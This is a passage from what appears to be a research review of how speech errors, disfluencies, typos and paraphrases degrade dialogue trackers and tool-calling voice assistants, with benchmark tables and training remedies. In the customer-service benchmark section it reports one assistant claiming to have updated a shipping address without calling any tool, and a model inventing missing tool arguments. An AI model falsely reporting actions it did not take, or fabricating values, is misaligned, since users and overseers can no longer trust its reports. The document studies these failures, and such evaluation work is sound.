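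Even a good recogniser loses information. GPT-4o answered 64.39% of the questions correctly from the original text but 60.70% from Whisper's transcripts of undisturbed speech. The relative scores don't include this loss because they use the lower figure as the baseline. The pipeline's score also fell sharply under severe disruption, to 0.58 when speakers repeated sounds anywhere in a word and to 0.52 when a long digression followed the question.

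A transcript also leaves out most of the timing and intonation, which may be the only sign of a self-correction when the user doesn't add a phrase such as "sorry". SpokenWOZ provides some evidence that the audio is useful. Adding audio to SPACE's transcripts raised JGA from 22.73% to 24.09%, and matching each word with its piece of audio raised it to 25.65%. In one SpokenWOZ conversation, the recogniser missed a digit of an identity number that is audible in the recording, so a tracker couldn't have recovered the digit from the transcript of that turn alone.

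### How far simulated results carry over

*VocalBench-DF* used only synthetic speech, so its scores, like LAUG's, may not predict results on real speech. The studies that tested both simulated and real speech show roughly how much of the loss on real speech a simulation reproduces. The table gives losses in points of F1 for LAUG and JGA for the other two. The human speakers used their own words.

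| System | Loss on synthetic speech | Loss on human speech | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, in LAUG | 11.1 | 28.2 | 39% |
| MILU, in LAUG | 13.4 | 27.8 | 48% |
| Winning system, in DSTC11 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 60% |
| Largest tracker with Whisper, in DSTC11 | 17.1 | 21.8 | 78% |

The simulation understated the loss in every case. It came closest in DSTC11, where the human speech was closer to a reading of the original text. It captured less than half of the loss in LAUG's test, where people had more freedom in what they said and recorded themselves in ordinary surroundings. With only two datasets, each testing different tasks, no fixed correction factor would be reliable.

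Synthetic tests of speech recognisers can also understate errors on real speech, especially when the recogniser was trained on the same kind of synthetic speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained on real recordings of children had a word error rate of 8.8% on one set of real recordings and 4.4% on its synthetic counterpart. For a recogniser trained on synthetic speech, the rates were 16.4% and 2.1%.

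DSTC11 shows a similar effect in dialogue. When Soltau and colleagues trained the largest tracker on written text, it scored 4.2 points lower on text read aloud by people than on text read by the synthetic voice. When they trained it on transcripts of synthetic speech, the difference was 6.6 points.

Simulated noise is better at predicting how systems compare. In LAUG, BERT beat MILU on both simulated and real speech. In DSTC11, Soltau and colleagues' three sizes of tracker ranked in the same order whether the speech came from synthetic voices, people reading the text or people using their own words. In CheckDST, trackers that generate values were more robust to LAUG's simulated paraphrases and disfluencies than trackers that copy values. The same was broadly true on real speech in DSTC10 and SpokenWOZ, although the winning DSTC10 systems also had better training data.

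Small differences on synthetic speech are less reliable for predicting results on real speech. Soltau and colleagues trained their middle-sized tracker once on written text and once on transcripts of synthetic speech. The version trained on transcripts did better on the synthetic voice (29.5% against 29.1%) but worse on people reading the text (24.8% against 25.1%). A developer who relied on the synthetic test would have chosen the version that did slightly worse with people.

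It is less clear whether simulation correctly predicts which kind of noise does the most harm. LAUG's simulated speech errors lowered BERT's performance more than twice as much as its paraphrases did, and recognition errors also did more harm than new wording in DSTC11. With LAUG's real speakers, however, wording was the most common single cause of error. Speech features and noise together may have caused more errors than wording, but the categories overlap, so they can't be compared exactly. In San Francisco, recognition errors accounted for only a small part of TripPy's drop in performance. The rest came from wording and new names, whose effects the experiment couldn't separate.

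A small set of real recordings can make a simulation more useful. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, estimated that an ordinary synthetic test set provided only as much evidence as about ten real recordings from the Common Voice collection. Cloning the voices of speakers in a small real sample, and using that sample to decide how to process the audio, raised the estimate to between 70 and 122 recordings.

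## What does noisy input do to assistants that call tools?

State trackers record what a user wants. An assistant built on a large language model can also act on it by calling tools, which are functions that search for flights, book tickets or change an address. If the assistant misreads a date, it may book a ticket for the wrong day.

### Tool calls as slot filling

A developer gives the model a list of functions and describes each one and its arguments. When a user makes a request, the model picks a function and writes a call as text, with a value for each argument. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or replies to the user.

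Picking the function resembles recognising an intent, and writing its arguments resembles filling slots. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) call assigning the arguments "slot filling" in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, and *Tool-R0* (2026) converts SNIPS, an older test of intents and slots, into a test of function calling. The main difference is that the model reads the list of functions along with the request, so a developer can add a function without retraining the model.

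*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants that could call a function named search_flights, which takes a destination and a date. In one recording, a traveller asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the request to Milan on June 3. The table shows four calls an assistant could make.

| What the assistant takes in | Destination | Date | Does the call run? | Is it right? |
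|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole request | Milan | June 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Everything except the new date | Milan | June 1 | Yes | No |
| "Third", misheard as "thirtieth" | Milan | June 30 | Yes | No |
| No date | Milan | – | No | – |

Only the call without a date fails visibly. Software can check that a call includes a date and that the date is real, but June 1 passes both checks.

### Reworded requests and strict answer keys

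Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor took 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, and had Llama 3.1 70B reword them. One of the two checked 50 of the new versions and found no change in meaning. They then compared each model's calls with an answer key. These are five of the nine models they tested:

| Model | Original wording, % correct | Reworded, % correct |
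|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 |

Much of this loss comes from the scoring. For example, one request for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" was reworded to use "Miami,FL", and the models then gave the location as "Miami, FL". The answer key accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and even "FL" alone, but not "Miami, FL", so these correct calls counted as errors.

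Between 70% and 90% of the errors were argument values that didn't match the answer key, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor blame the scoring for most of the failures. Their figures for Llama 3.1 70B, which failed 7 of the original requests and 35 of the reworded ones, allow a rough check. If 70% to 90% of those 35 were mismatched values, only 3 to 10 errors were of other kinds, about as many as the model made on the original wording. Mismatched values could therefore account for nearly all of the 28 extra failures. But some mismatched values may have been wrong, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor don't report how many were. The model's real loss is therefore between almost nothing and 14 points.

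They suggest comparing values by meaning instead. Lin and colleagues do this by having GPT-4o judge the arguments, so "August 20" matches "2026-08-20", a harmless difference that a strict answer key would count as an error. But they also tell GPT-4o to accept numbers that are off by up to 5%, so it could miss errors that matter to the user, such as converting 1,040 dollars when the user asked for 1,000.

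Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor also kept the original wording and added about three related functions to each list. Accuracy fell much less, by 1% to 8% of its original value, but these errors were real. For example, when asked for Manchester United's ranking, one model requested the whole league table. All nine models date from January 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) have since released stronger ones.

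### Typing compared with talking

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared typing errors with spoken phrasing. None of the models they tested used tools, despite the word "agents" in the title. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4) answered single questions from three sets of school maths problems, one set of programming tasks and two multiple-choice tests. The results are indirect evidence about tool calls, since a model must also keep track of the details of a request to write correct arguments.

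A program generated the typing errors by simulating presses of neighbouring or extra keys, swapping or doubling letters, and leaving out a space. As a control, it also replaced letters at random, and it left all numbers unchanged.

To imitate speech, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote each question as someone might say it in conversation or in a prepared talk. Other versions imitate the output of dictation software, which often tidies up what a person said. A program also made single changes to the written questions, such as adding fillers. Hu and colleagues used no audio, so the spoken versions contain no real speech recognition errors.

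The examples below come from a problem about how many sheets of paper Miguel uses in a month. Losses are in points, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Change | Example | Maths (GSM8K) | Programming | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational speech | "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads" | 5.7 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Prepared speech | "So, Miguel uses two pads of paper each week." | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
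| Conversational speech, compressed by a model | "How many sheets does Miguel use in a month if" | 26.3 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| Fillers added to the written question | "Um, Miguel uses 2 pads um, of paper" | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Neighbouring key | "paoer" | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Swapped letters | "sehets" | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Missing space | "aweek" | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The six spoken versions, including the tidied ones, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.2 points, while the six typing errors lowered it by about 1.7 points. The difference appeared only in maths and programming, where the model had to construct an answer. On the multiple-choice tests, speech and typing errors both lowered accuracy by about the same small amount.

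Compression lowered accuracy by far the most, partly because it changed the meaning of some questions. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that compressed the questions, was also used to check them, and it labeled 27% of the compressed versions as different in meaning from the originals. With those excluded, the models lost 15% of their accuracy instead of 24%. Because the same model did both the compressing and the checking, it may have missed other changes.

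Adding fillers to a written question lowered accuracy, but removing them from conversational speech didn't raise it. The conversational phrasing that remains seems to be enough to lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues examined 20 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in writing but not in conversational form. In 11 of them it dropped a fact or attached it to the wrong thing, and in five it lost track of the final question. It made no arithmetic errors. In one problem, each of two DVDs can be played 1,000 times. Llama interpreted the spoken version as 1,000 plays for both together and answered 509 instead of 1,509. A similar mistake in a tool call could put a correct value in the wrong argument.

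Hu and colleagues explain the losses by how many of the question's original tokens survive. Across 18 kinds of change, the share of surviving tokens correlated at 0.79 with the change in accuracy. Compression kept only 52% of the tokens, while replacing words with others that sound alike kept 99% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. But the share is a crude measure, because losing "the" counts as much as losing a word that the answer depends on.

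It also doesn't explain why letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering helped more with typos than with conversational speech, even though a replaced letter usually destroys a token. On 164 maths problems, reasoning cut the loss from random letters from 7.3 points to zero and the loss from neighbouring keys from 6.8 to 1.8. The loss from conversational speech barely changed, from 6.4 points to 5.5. A model that reasons may be able to work out a misspelt word from context, but have more trouble working out what each fact refers to in a long spoken sentence.

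For tool calls, the largest gap in this study is that the program did not alter numbers. If a user mistypes "June 3" as "June 4", an assistant cannot correct that single-key error by reasoning about the sentence.

### Acting before the user has finished

Lin and colleagues tested tool calls directly, using 100 recordings of 12 people speaking into everyday microphones. The tasks involve travel, personal finance, housing and online shopping, and many need several calls. An assistant completes a task only if it makes exactly the expected calls with the right arguments.

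Five of the six assistants process speech directly. The sixth is a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the speech and GPT-4o calls the tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks each assistant completed, overall and for three of the five kinds of disfluency, and how often it called a tool before the user had finished speaking.

| Assistant | All tasks | With fillers | With pauses | With self-corrections | Early calls |
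|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60 | 62 | 56 | 59 | 11% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54 | 59 | 50 | 35 | 17% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49 | 62 | 44 | 47 | 18% |
| Whisper, then GPT-4o | 45 | 45 | 44 | 18 | Not given |
| Grok | 43 | 48 | 33 | 29 | 42% |
| Ultravox | 41 | 41 | 33 | 35 | 23% |

These scores are based on few recordings. Lin and colleagues describe 21 tasks with self-corrections, but every score in that column is a multiple of 1/17, which implies that 17 were scored. If so, GPT-Realtime leads Gemini Live 2.5 there by only two recordings.

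There are also no fluent versions of the same requests, so the scores don't directly measure how much harm the disfluencies did. If no recording counts twice, the percentages imply that 86 recordings contain one of the five kinds of disfluency and 14 contain none of them. On those 14, the six assistants together completed about 52% of their attempts, compared with 53% on recordings with fillers and 37% on those with self-corrections. This rough comparison suggests that fillers do little harm and self-corrections do more, as in LAUG, although the tasks also differ in difficulty.

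Part of the problem is timing. In the recording about Rome and Milan, Gemini Live 3.1 began searching for Rome 2.27 seconds before the traveller finished speaking. The pipeline made its call after the traveller had finished but also used Rome. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Whisper completing its transcript before the correction came. In *VocalBench-DF*, Whisper and GPT-4o performed almost as well when speakers corrected themselves, so GPT-4o can interpret a correction if the transcript includes it.

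Lin and colleagues write that only GPT-Realtime applied both of the traveller's corrections, but in their own scores Gemini Live 2.5 and Ultravox also got the arguments right. Grok got the arguments wrong, yet its spoken reply passed GPT-4o's evaluation. A user who heard only the reply might not have noticed the mistake.

An early call does little harm if the assistant is only searching, because it can search again. Booking a ticket or changing the account that pays a bill is harder to undo. The benchmark's pass criterion doesn't distinguish between these cases. An assistant that searched for Rome, heard the correction and then searched for Milan would fail for making an extra call, even if it gave the traveller the right flights.

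Waiting for the user to finish prevents early calls. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) reuses the benchmark with newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. One version of Ultravox did better on some measures, which the paper attributes to the model taking turns with the user and never calling a tool too soon. But waiting can make an assistant slow, and it can still mistake a long pause for the end of a request.

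### When the assistant can ask

When a test uses a recorded conversation, the assistant can't get answers to its questions. If it asks the traveller "Did you say the first or the third?", the test ends and the assistant fails, although a real traveller would have answered. In an interactive test, another language model plays the customer and replies to whatever the assistant says.

The best-known tests of this kind are τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, in which assistants handle customer service requests. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, an assistant passes a τ-bench task if the database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received all the necessary information. An assistant that mishears a date can therefore still get full credit if it checks the date with the customer and then books the right flight.

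*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) turns 278 τ²-bench tasks into phone calls about shopping, flights and telephone services. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, including "um" and "uh", and a synthetic voice speaks them. In many of the shopping tasks, customers make ambiguous requests or change their minds. The benchmark has clean calls, with American accents and no background noise or interruptions by the caller, and realistic calls, which add varied accents, noise, coughs and interruptions.

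| Assistant | Clean calls, % completed | Realistic calls, % completed |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Voice Agent | 51 | 38 |
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49 | 35 |
| Google, Gemini Live 2.5 | 31 | 26 |

In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 54%. The best voice assistant was only 3 points behind GPT-4.1 on clean calls, so much of its 34-point gap to GPT-5 may reflect weaker reasoning rather than trouble with speech. Ray and colleagues didn't vary fillers separately, so the difference between clean and realistic calls doesn't isolate their effect.

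In the shopping tasks, the effect of each change varied by assistant. Accents alone lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by 1. Interruptions and other changes in turn-taking lowered OpenAI's score by 14 points and Google's by 11, while xAI's rose by 4. A developer who tests one assistant could be wrong to assume that others have the same weaknesses.

Asking customers to repeat information often didn't help. Ray and colleagues had told the assistants to have customers spell out names and email addresses, and to ask for the spelling again if an identity check failed. The assistants still misheard names that were spelled out, and they couldn't do anything else for the customer until the identity check succeeded.

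Ray and colleagues also looked for the first serious error in 91 failed conversations from selected tasks. The assistant made a logical error in 29, misheard something in 26 and hallucinated in 12. One assistant told a customer that it had updated a shipping address without calling any tool. The simulated customer was at fault in 14 conversations.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the customers' written messages in τ²-bench harder to understand. The customers give vague or contradictory instructions, add irrelevant details, drift off topic or test the limits of what the assistant knows. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by four of the models, all using reasoning.

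| Model | Ordinary customers | Noisy customers | Faulty tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73 | 65 | 57 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 |

Three of these models lost 8 or 9 points when customer input was noisy, and more when tools failed or returned bad data. Wang and colleagues used a quarter of the tasks, probably about 70, so a loss of 9 points is about six tasks. The noise is also partly adversarial, because they tuned the instructions for producing it to make o3 fail, though o3 lost only 2 points.

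Neither of these tests includes typos in the customer's messages. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) tells simulated users to make typos and to spread information over several messages, but it evaluates the simulated users rather than the assistants.

Scores on these tests also depend on how realistic the simulated customers are. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers are more patient than real people and never forget, which probably makes it easier for an assistant to recover by asking questions. *Lost in Simulation* argues more generally that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies the difference by replacing the simulated customers in τ-bench with humans while keeping the assistant and the scoring the same.

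According to *J-tau* (2026), some τ-bench tasks are still impossible to solve or have more than one valid outcome. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that some models nearly reach the maximum score on τ²-bench, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models than those in the table. A high score with cooperative customers is now little help in judging which assistant copes best with difficult ones.

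An interactive test can reward an assistant's questions only if it asks them, and some models guess instead. *System 1 agents* (2026) includes requests that leave out a detail the tool requires. Qwen3.8-27B invented such a detail 54 times, and the older Qwen3.5-27B did so 31 times. About 13% of Qwen3.8-27B's 1,832 total calls contained an invented value. Six other systems in the comparison invented none, so using a language model doesn't make guessing unavoidable.

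Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the assistant is about to do. Suppose that an argument is wrong with probability p, that asking corrects a wrong value with probability r, and that acting on the wrong value costs C. If the question itself costs the user q in time and patience, asking is worthwhile when

p × r × C > q.

Suppose the user can't get a refund on the 75.10-pound train ticket to Birmingham, the assistant gets the date wrong in 5% of bookings, and a question would correct 80% of these errors. Asking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 75.10, or about 3 pounds per booking. Most people would probably accept one short question to save that much. Before a search, C is only the few seconds that a second search takes, so the same question would mostly be a nuisance. If the assistant is as likely to mishear the answer as it was in many of Ray and colleagues' identity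 checks, r is low and asking aloud again saves much less.

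## Does training on noisy examples make a system robust?

Developers can prepare a dialogue system for noisy input by training it on noisy sentences before launch. They usually do this through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples to the training set. For instance, a developer could keep the sentence "I would like to leave Friday from Cambridge" and add "I would like to leave Friday from London, sorry, Cambridge" with the same correct answer. The model can then learn that the second city replaces the first. Augmentation works well when the same program generates the noise for training and testing, but it has helped much less with real speech.

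### Simulated noise and real speakers

Liu and colleagues used LAUG to produce as many noisy sentences as the original training set contained, a quarter of them from each of its four generators. They trained each model on the clean data first, then fine-tuned it on the enlarged set. These are BERT's F1 scores on MultiWOZ:

| Test set | Trained on clean text | Trained on both | Points regained | Share of the loss regained |
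|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.40 | 93.32 | – | – |
| Word perturbation | 90.96 | 92.23 | 1.27 | 52% |
| Paraphrasing | 88.51 | 89.45 | 0.94 | 19% |
| Speech recognition | 82.35 | 89.86 | 7.51 | 68% |
| Disfluency | 85.98 | 92.71 | 6.73 | 91% |
| Average of the four | 86.95 | 91.06 | 4.11 | 64% |
| Real speakers | 65.22 | 69.12 | 3.90 | 14% |

The extra training barely lowered BERT's performance on clean text and nearly eliminated the drop caused by disfluency. But LAUG takes its correction phrases from the same source for training and testing, so BERT could learn that a value before "sorry, I mean" doesn't count. It could also learn that "thirteen forty five" is a time. Paraphrases have no such regular pattern, which may be why training on them helped the least.

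This also helps to explain the small gain on real speech, where unfamiliar wording was the most common cause of BERT's errors. After augmentation, errors from unfamiliar wording fell only from 21 to 20, while those from features of speech fell from 14 to 11 and those from noise fell from 12 to 10. MILU, the model without pre-training, regained 12% of its loss on real speech. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because the same recogniser, DeepSpeech2, transcribed the real recordings and produced the noisy training sentences. A system that uses another recogniser would encounter different errors.

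Augmentation also removed most of the differences in robustness between models. When trained on clean data, the five models lost an average of 6.1 to 10.6 points on simulated noise, and CopyNet lost the most. With augmentation, they lost 1.9 to 2.8 points, and CopyNet lost the least. CopyNet's earlier weakness therefore came mostly from a lack of suitable training data, not from a fixed limit of models that generate their answers.

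The amount of noisy data needed depends on the model. BERT's scores on noisy text stopped improving once the added data reached about half the size of the original training set. GPT-2's scores kept rising until the added data was four times the size of the original set, the largest amount Liu and colleagues tried.

### Does training on one kind of noise help with another?

A developer can't anticipate everything users will do, so it matters whether training on one kind of noise also helps with others. In LAUG it hardly did. Liu and colleagues left each kind of noise out of BERT's training in turn, then tested BERT on the missing kind:

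| Test noise | Clean training only | Trained on the other three kinds | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word perturbation | 90.96 | 90.94 | 92.23 |
| Paraphrasing | 88.51 | 88.62 | 89.45 |
| Speech recognition | 82.35 | 83.48 | 89.86 |
| Disfluency | 85.98 | 85.22 | 92.71 |

When BERT was trained on other kinds of noise but not the kind being tested, it did about as well as it had with no noisy training. MILU's results were similar, except that it kept about three-quarters of its small gain on paraphrases without having trained on any.

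In the seven-noise suite, however, Sengupta and colleagues found that training on paraphrases raised BERT's intent accuracy on ATIS sentences with synonyms from 76.8% to 91.8%, slightly more than training on synonyms did. They call this effect cross-noise robustness transfer. The table shows some of their ATIS results, with one kind of noise added to the training data in each row.

| Noise added in training | Intent accuracy, synonyms | Intent accuracy, paraphrases | Slot F1, misspellings | Slot F1, capitals |
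|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 77.8 | 86.5 | 22.7 |
| Synonyms | 90.5 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 24.2 |
| Paraphrases | 91.8 | 91.4 | 85.9 | 27.3 |
| Misspellings | 81.7 | 84.1 | 94.6 | 50.1 |
| Abbreviations | 78.1 | 78.1 | 90.0 | 36.2 |
| Capitals | 82.3 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 94.9 |
| Punctuation | 85.6 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 14.3 |
| Word forms | 75.7 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 18.6 |

Training on one kind of noise may help with similar kinds. This would explain the results of both studies, since paraphrases often contain synonyms, while a misheard station name has little in common with a swapped pair of words. It also fits the finding that training on misspellings improves slot labelling on abbreviations, and vice versa, since both make the tokeniser break words into unfamiliar pieces.

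The resemblance between training noise and test noise isn't always visible to a reader. Capitals look nothing like misspellings, but both break words into small pieces, and training on misspellings more than doubled the slot score on capitals. Paraphrase training also raised that score, even on SNIPS, though only from 5.0 to 9.2. These results contradict Sengupta and colleagues' claim that no other noise helps with capitals. On ATIS, paraphrase training also raised the slot score on sentences with added punctuation from 87.8 to 93.1. The paraphrases came from translating sentences into Chinese and back, and translation software often adds punctuation, so they contained some of the noise in that test.

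Similarity between the training noise and the test noise doesn't explain some other results. Training on punctuation raised intent accuracy on synonyms by 8.8 points, while training on changed word forms, which seems closer to substituting synonyms, didn't help. Sengupta and colleagues also tried splitting ordinary words at random during training, so that "fly" sometimes became "f" and "ly". This raised accuracy on synonyms to 87.8%, even though it introduced no synonyms.

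A weakness specific to ATIS may explain these exceptions. BERT had learned to rely on a few words, such as "flight", and many kinds of extra training might reduce that reliance. One such association could affect many of the 225 test sentences, so a narrow change in the model could change the score a lot. On SNIPS, BERT already recognised 98.5% of the intents in sentences with synonyms, which left almost nothing to improve. Even on ATIS, paraphrase training lowered the slot score on synonyms from 91.0 to 90.1. Developers should therefore not expect a 15-point transfer in other systems. Training on each kind of noise they expect is safer.

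### Training on all seven kinds at once

Sengupta and colleagues next trained single models on a mixture of noise. Their best mixture used different amounts of each kind, such as capitals in 50% and synonyms in 10%, chosen by performance on validation data. It raised intent accuracy by 10.8 points and slot F1 by 15, averaged over the two datasets.

The capitals tests account for about three-quarters of the gain in intent accuracy and four-fifths of the gain in slot F1. Without them, each average gain is only about 3 points. The uncased version of BERT would avoid the problem with capitals, so the mixture is most useful for ATIS intents and for slots in abbreviated sentences. Intent accuracy on ATIS rose by about 14 points on both paraphrases and synonyms, and slot F1 on abbreviated sentences rose by 14.0 points on ATIS and 7.6 on SNIPS.

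Training on the mixture lowered scores on clean text by at most 1.2 points, in slot F1 on SNIPS. On ATIS, intent accuracy fell by 0.4 points and slot F1 stayed the same. Training also took longer because there was more data.

The results for misspellings are more encouraging than those from LAUG's real-speech test. A program made the training misspellings by imitating keyboard errors, while the test used misspellings made by people. Training on the artificial misspellings still raised slot F1 on ATIS from 86.5 to 94.6, close to the score on clean text. Artificial noise can therefore prepare a model for natural errors when it imitates them closely.

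Adding misspellings during pre-training was much less effective than adding them to the task's training data. Sengupta and colleagues continued BERT's pre-training on books and Wikipedia for 9,500 steps, with misspellings in 5% of the text. This raised slot F1 on misspelt sentences by only 0.3 points on ATIS and 0.7 on SNIPS, compared with 8.1 and 4.1 points when the misspellings were in the task's training data. The comparison favors the task data, which had a higher misspelling rate of 20%, but the difference is large. During pre-training, BERT can learn what a misspelt word means, but not which slot it belongs to.

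### Training against the worst small change

Augmentation requires someone to choose the noise in advance. Adversarial training instead searches for small changes that increase the model's error and trains the model to withstand them. Peng and colleagues used it on SOLOIST in the hope that it would also help with ordinary variation in language. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(x + δ; θ) ].

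Here x is a dialogue turn written as word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. δ is a small change to the embeddings, θ is the model's weights, L is the training loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step follows the gradient to search for the δ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Peng and colleagues combined this with standard training when they trained SOLOIST on general dialogue data and again when they fine-tuned it on each domain's 50 dialogues.

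SOLOIST's average over all RADDLE tests rose from 59.09 to 61.03. The table shows the results for the four MultiWOZ domains.

| Test set | JGA, standard | JGA, adversarial | Combined, standard | Combined, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.17 | 55.47 | 76.13 | 79.06 |
| Paraphrase | 40.27 | 42.11 | 64.89 | 71.13 |
| Shorter | 37.18 | 38.28 | 63.61 | 69.89 |
| Wordier | 38.21 | 40.02 | 65.71 | 69.36 |
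| Typos | 22.73 | 23.30 | 57.77 | 63.17 |
| Speech errors | 36.81 | 39.02 | 70.48 | 72.33 |

Adversarial training raised SOLOIST's JGA on every test, but it did so most on the original dialogues. The gap between clean and noisy input widened slightly, so SOLOIST became better at tracking state without becoming more robust at it. The results were more favorable on the Combined score, where the gap narrowed for every kind of noise except speech errors. On typos, the Combined score rose by 5.4 points even though JGA barely changed.

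Tracking may have improved so little on typos because they change the model's input differently than adversarial training does. Adversarial training moves the embedding of "Cambridge" a short distance, to a point that may not correspond to any word. The misspelling "Cambrigde" replaces that embedding with those of several word fragments, which is probably a much larger change than any in the model's training.

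Adversarial training also lowered the F1 for detecting out-of-domain utterances from 96.18 to 89.94. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model trained to handle noisy input also accepts remarks it should flag as out-of-domain. For example, a system that ignores small differences in a booking request may treat a suggestion to go for a walk as part of the booking.

Logit pairing uses noisy copies like those in augmentation but adds a penalty when the model treats the two versions differently. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible answer before converting them to probabilities. For a sentence x and its noisy copy x̃, the penalty is the distance between their intent logits, I(x) and I(x̃), plus the distance between the slot logits of matching values:

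penalty = average of ‖I(x) − I(x̃)‖ + average of ‖S(x) − S(x̃)‖.

In principle, this should teach the model to ignore the noise. But when Sengupta and colleagues added it to their mixture, the average gain on ATIS was 5.9 points for intents and 11.9 for slots, compared with 8.3 and 14.4 for the best mixture alone. On SNIPS, the intent gain was the same and the slot gain was 0.8 points smaller. Training on the noisy copies seems to have taught the model most of what it could learn from the pairs.

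### Practising the underlying skills

PrefineDST, a tracker introduced in *Know Thy Strengths*, is never trained on the kinds of noise used to test it. Cho and colleagues first trained the language model BART on eight tasks outside dialogue, each written as an instruction with a text answer, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary MultiWOZ dialogues. They chose tasks that require a model to understand paraphrases, copy exact words from a text or work out what a reference such as "the same day" means.

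PrefineDST reached a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 55.7% on clean text, compared with 52.5% for the BART tracker without the extra tasks. Its consistent JGA was also higher than the BART tracker's, at 46.1% compared with 43.0% on paraphrases and 41.8% compared with 36.5% on disfluencies.

PrefineDST does better on paraphrases mostly because it is a better tracker in general. Of the turns each model got right on clean text, PrefineDST also got 83% right after paraphrasing, and the plain BART tracker got 82%. With disfluencies, the figures were 75% and 70%, so PrefineDST was more robust to them as well as more accurate.

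The extra tasks helped little with unseen names. Consistent JGA on scrambled names rose only from 9.8% to 11.0%, even though Cho and colleagues had included training in copying. MUPPET-DST, which had trained on more than 40 tasks, reached only 7.8%. Training on examples with new values seems to help more. When Li and colleagues retrained the TripPy tracker on CoCo's altered conversations, its JGA on their hardest test rose by more than 20 points.

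### Fine-tuning large language models on noisy requests

BERT and SOLOIST learned a narrow task from labeled examples, so noisy copies of those examples could cover much of what they needed to learn. A general language model has to handle all kinds of requests, and recent attempts to make such models robust through fine-tuning have produced smaller gains.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 instructions. They varied the share of noisy instructions from none to all, adding noise by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. They then tested the models on MMLU's exam questions, with noise in every instruction. Models trained only on noisy instructions scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than models trained only on clean ones. The training therefore made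 the models only slightly more robust, and it hardly changed their scores on clean instructions.

The gains were larger on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but part of the improvement only reversed a loss caused by fine-tuning on clean instructions. With noise in every instruction, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 54.9 before any fine-tuning, 50.6 after clean fine-tuning, and 54.8 after fine-tuning on a set in which half the instructions were noisy. The study's results on noisy maths problems are hard to trust. More noise shouldn't make the problems easier, but the same model scored about 13% with a quarter of the instructions altered and about 45% with all of them altered.

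Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to try to reduce the accuracy it loses on spoken phrasing. They collected the model's correct answers to written questions, then trained it to give the same answers to spoken versions. To save computing resources, they trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, leaving the original weights unchanged. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

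| Training | Written questions | Conversational speech | Prepared speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Larger adapter, stronger training | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Smaller adapter, gentler training | 60.3 | 56.5 | 58.5 |

Stronger training closed the gap between written and conversational questions, but mostly by making the model worse at written ones. Gentler training preserved most of the written score but didn't help with conversational ones. Hu and colleagues also tried a penalty, similar to logit pairing, that pushed the model's internal representations of the two versions closer together. It didn't help either. They conclude that light fine-tuning can't remove the harm. Since they tested one model and a few settings, their results don't rule out a benefit from more extensive training.

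### Correcting the input or the answer

Another approach cleans up the request and leaves the model unchanged. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, use one prompt to correct errors in the input and a second, based on the corrected text, to guide the model's answer. They report accuracy only slightly below that on clean input, but they designed the method for deliberate attacks, so the result may not apply to ordinary typing. Alajrami and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of text classification by Agrawal and colleagues, in which having models repeatedly clean their own input worked better than combining several predictions or aligning the model's representations of clean and noisy text.

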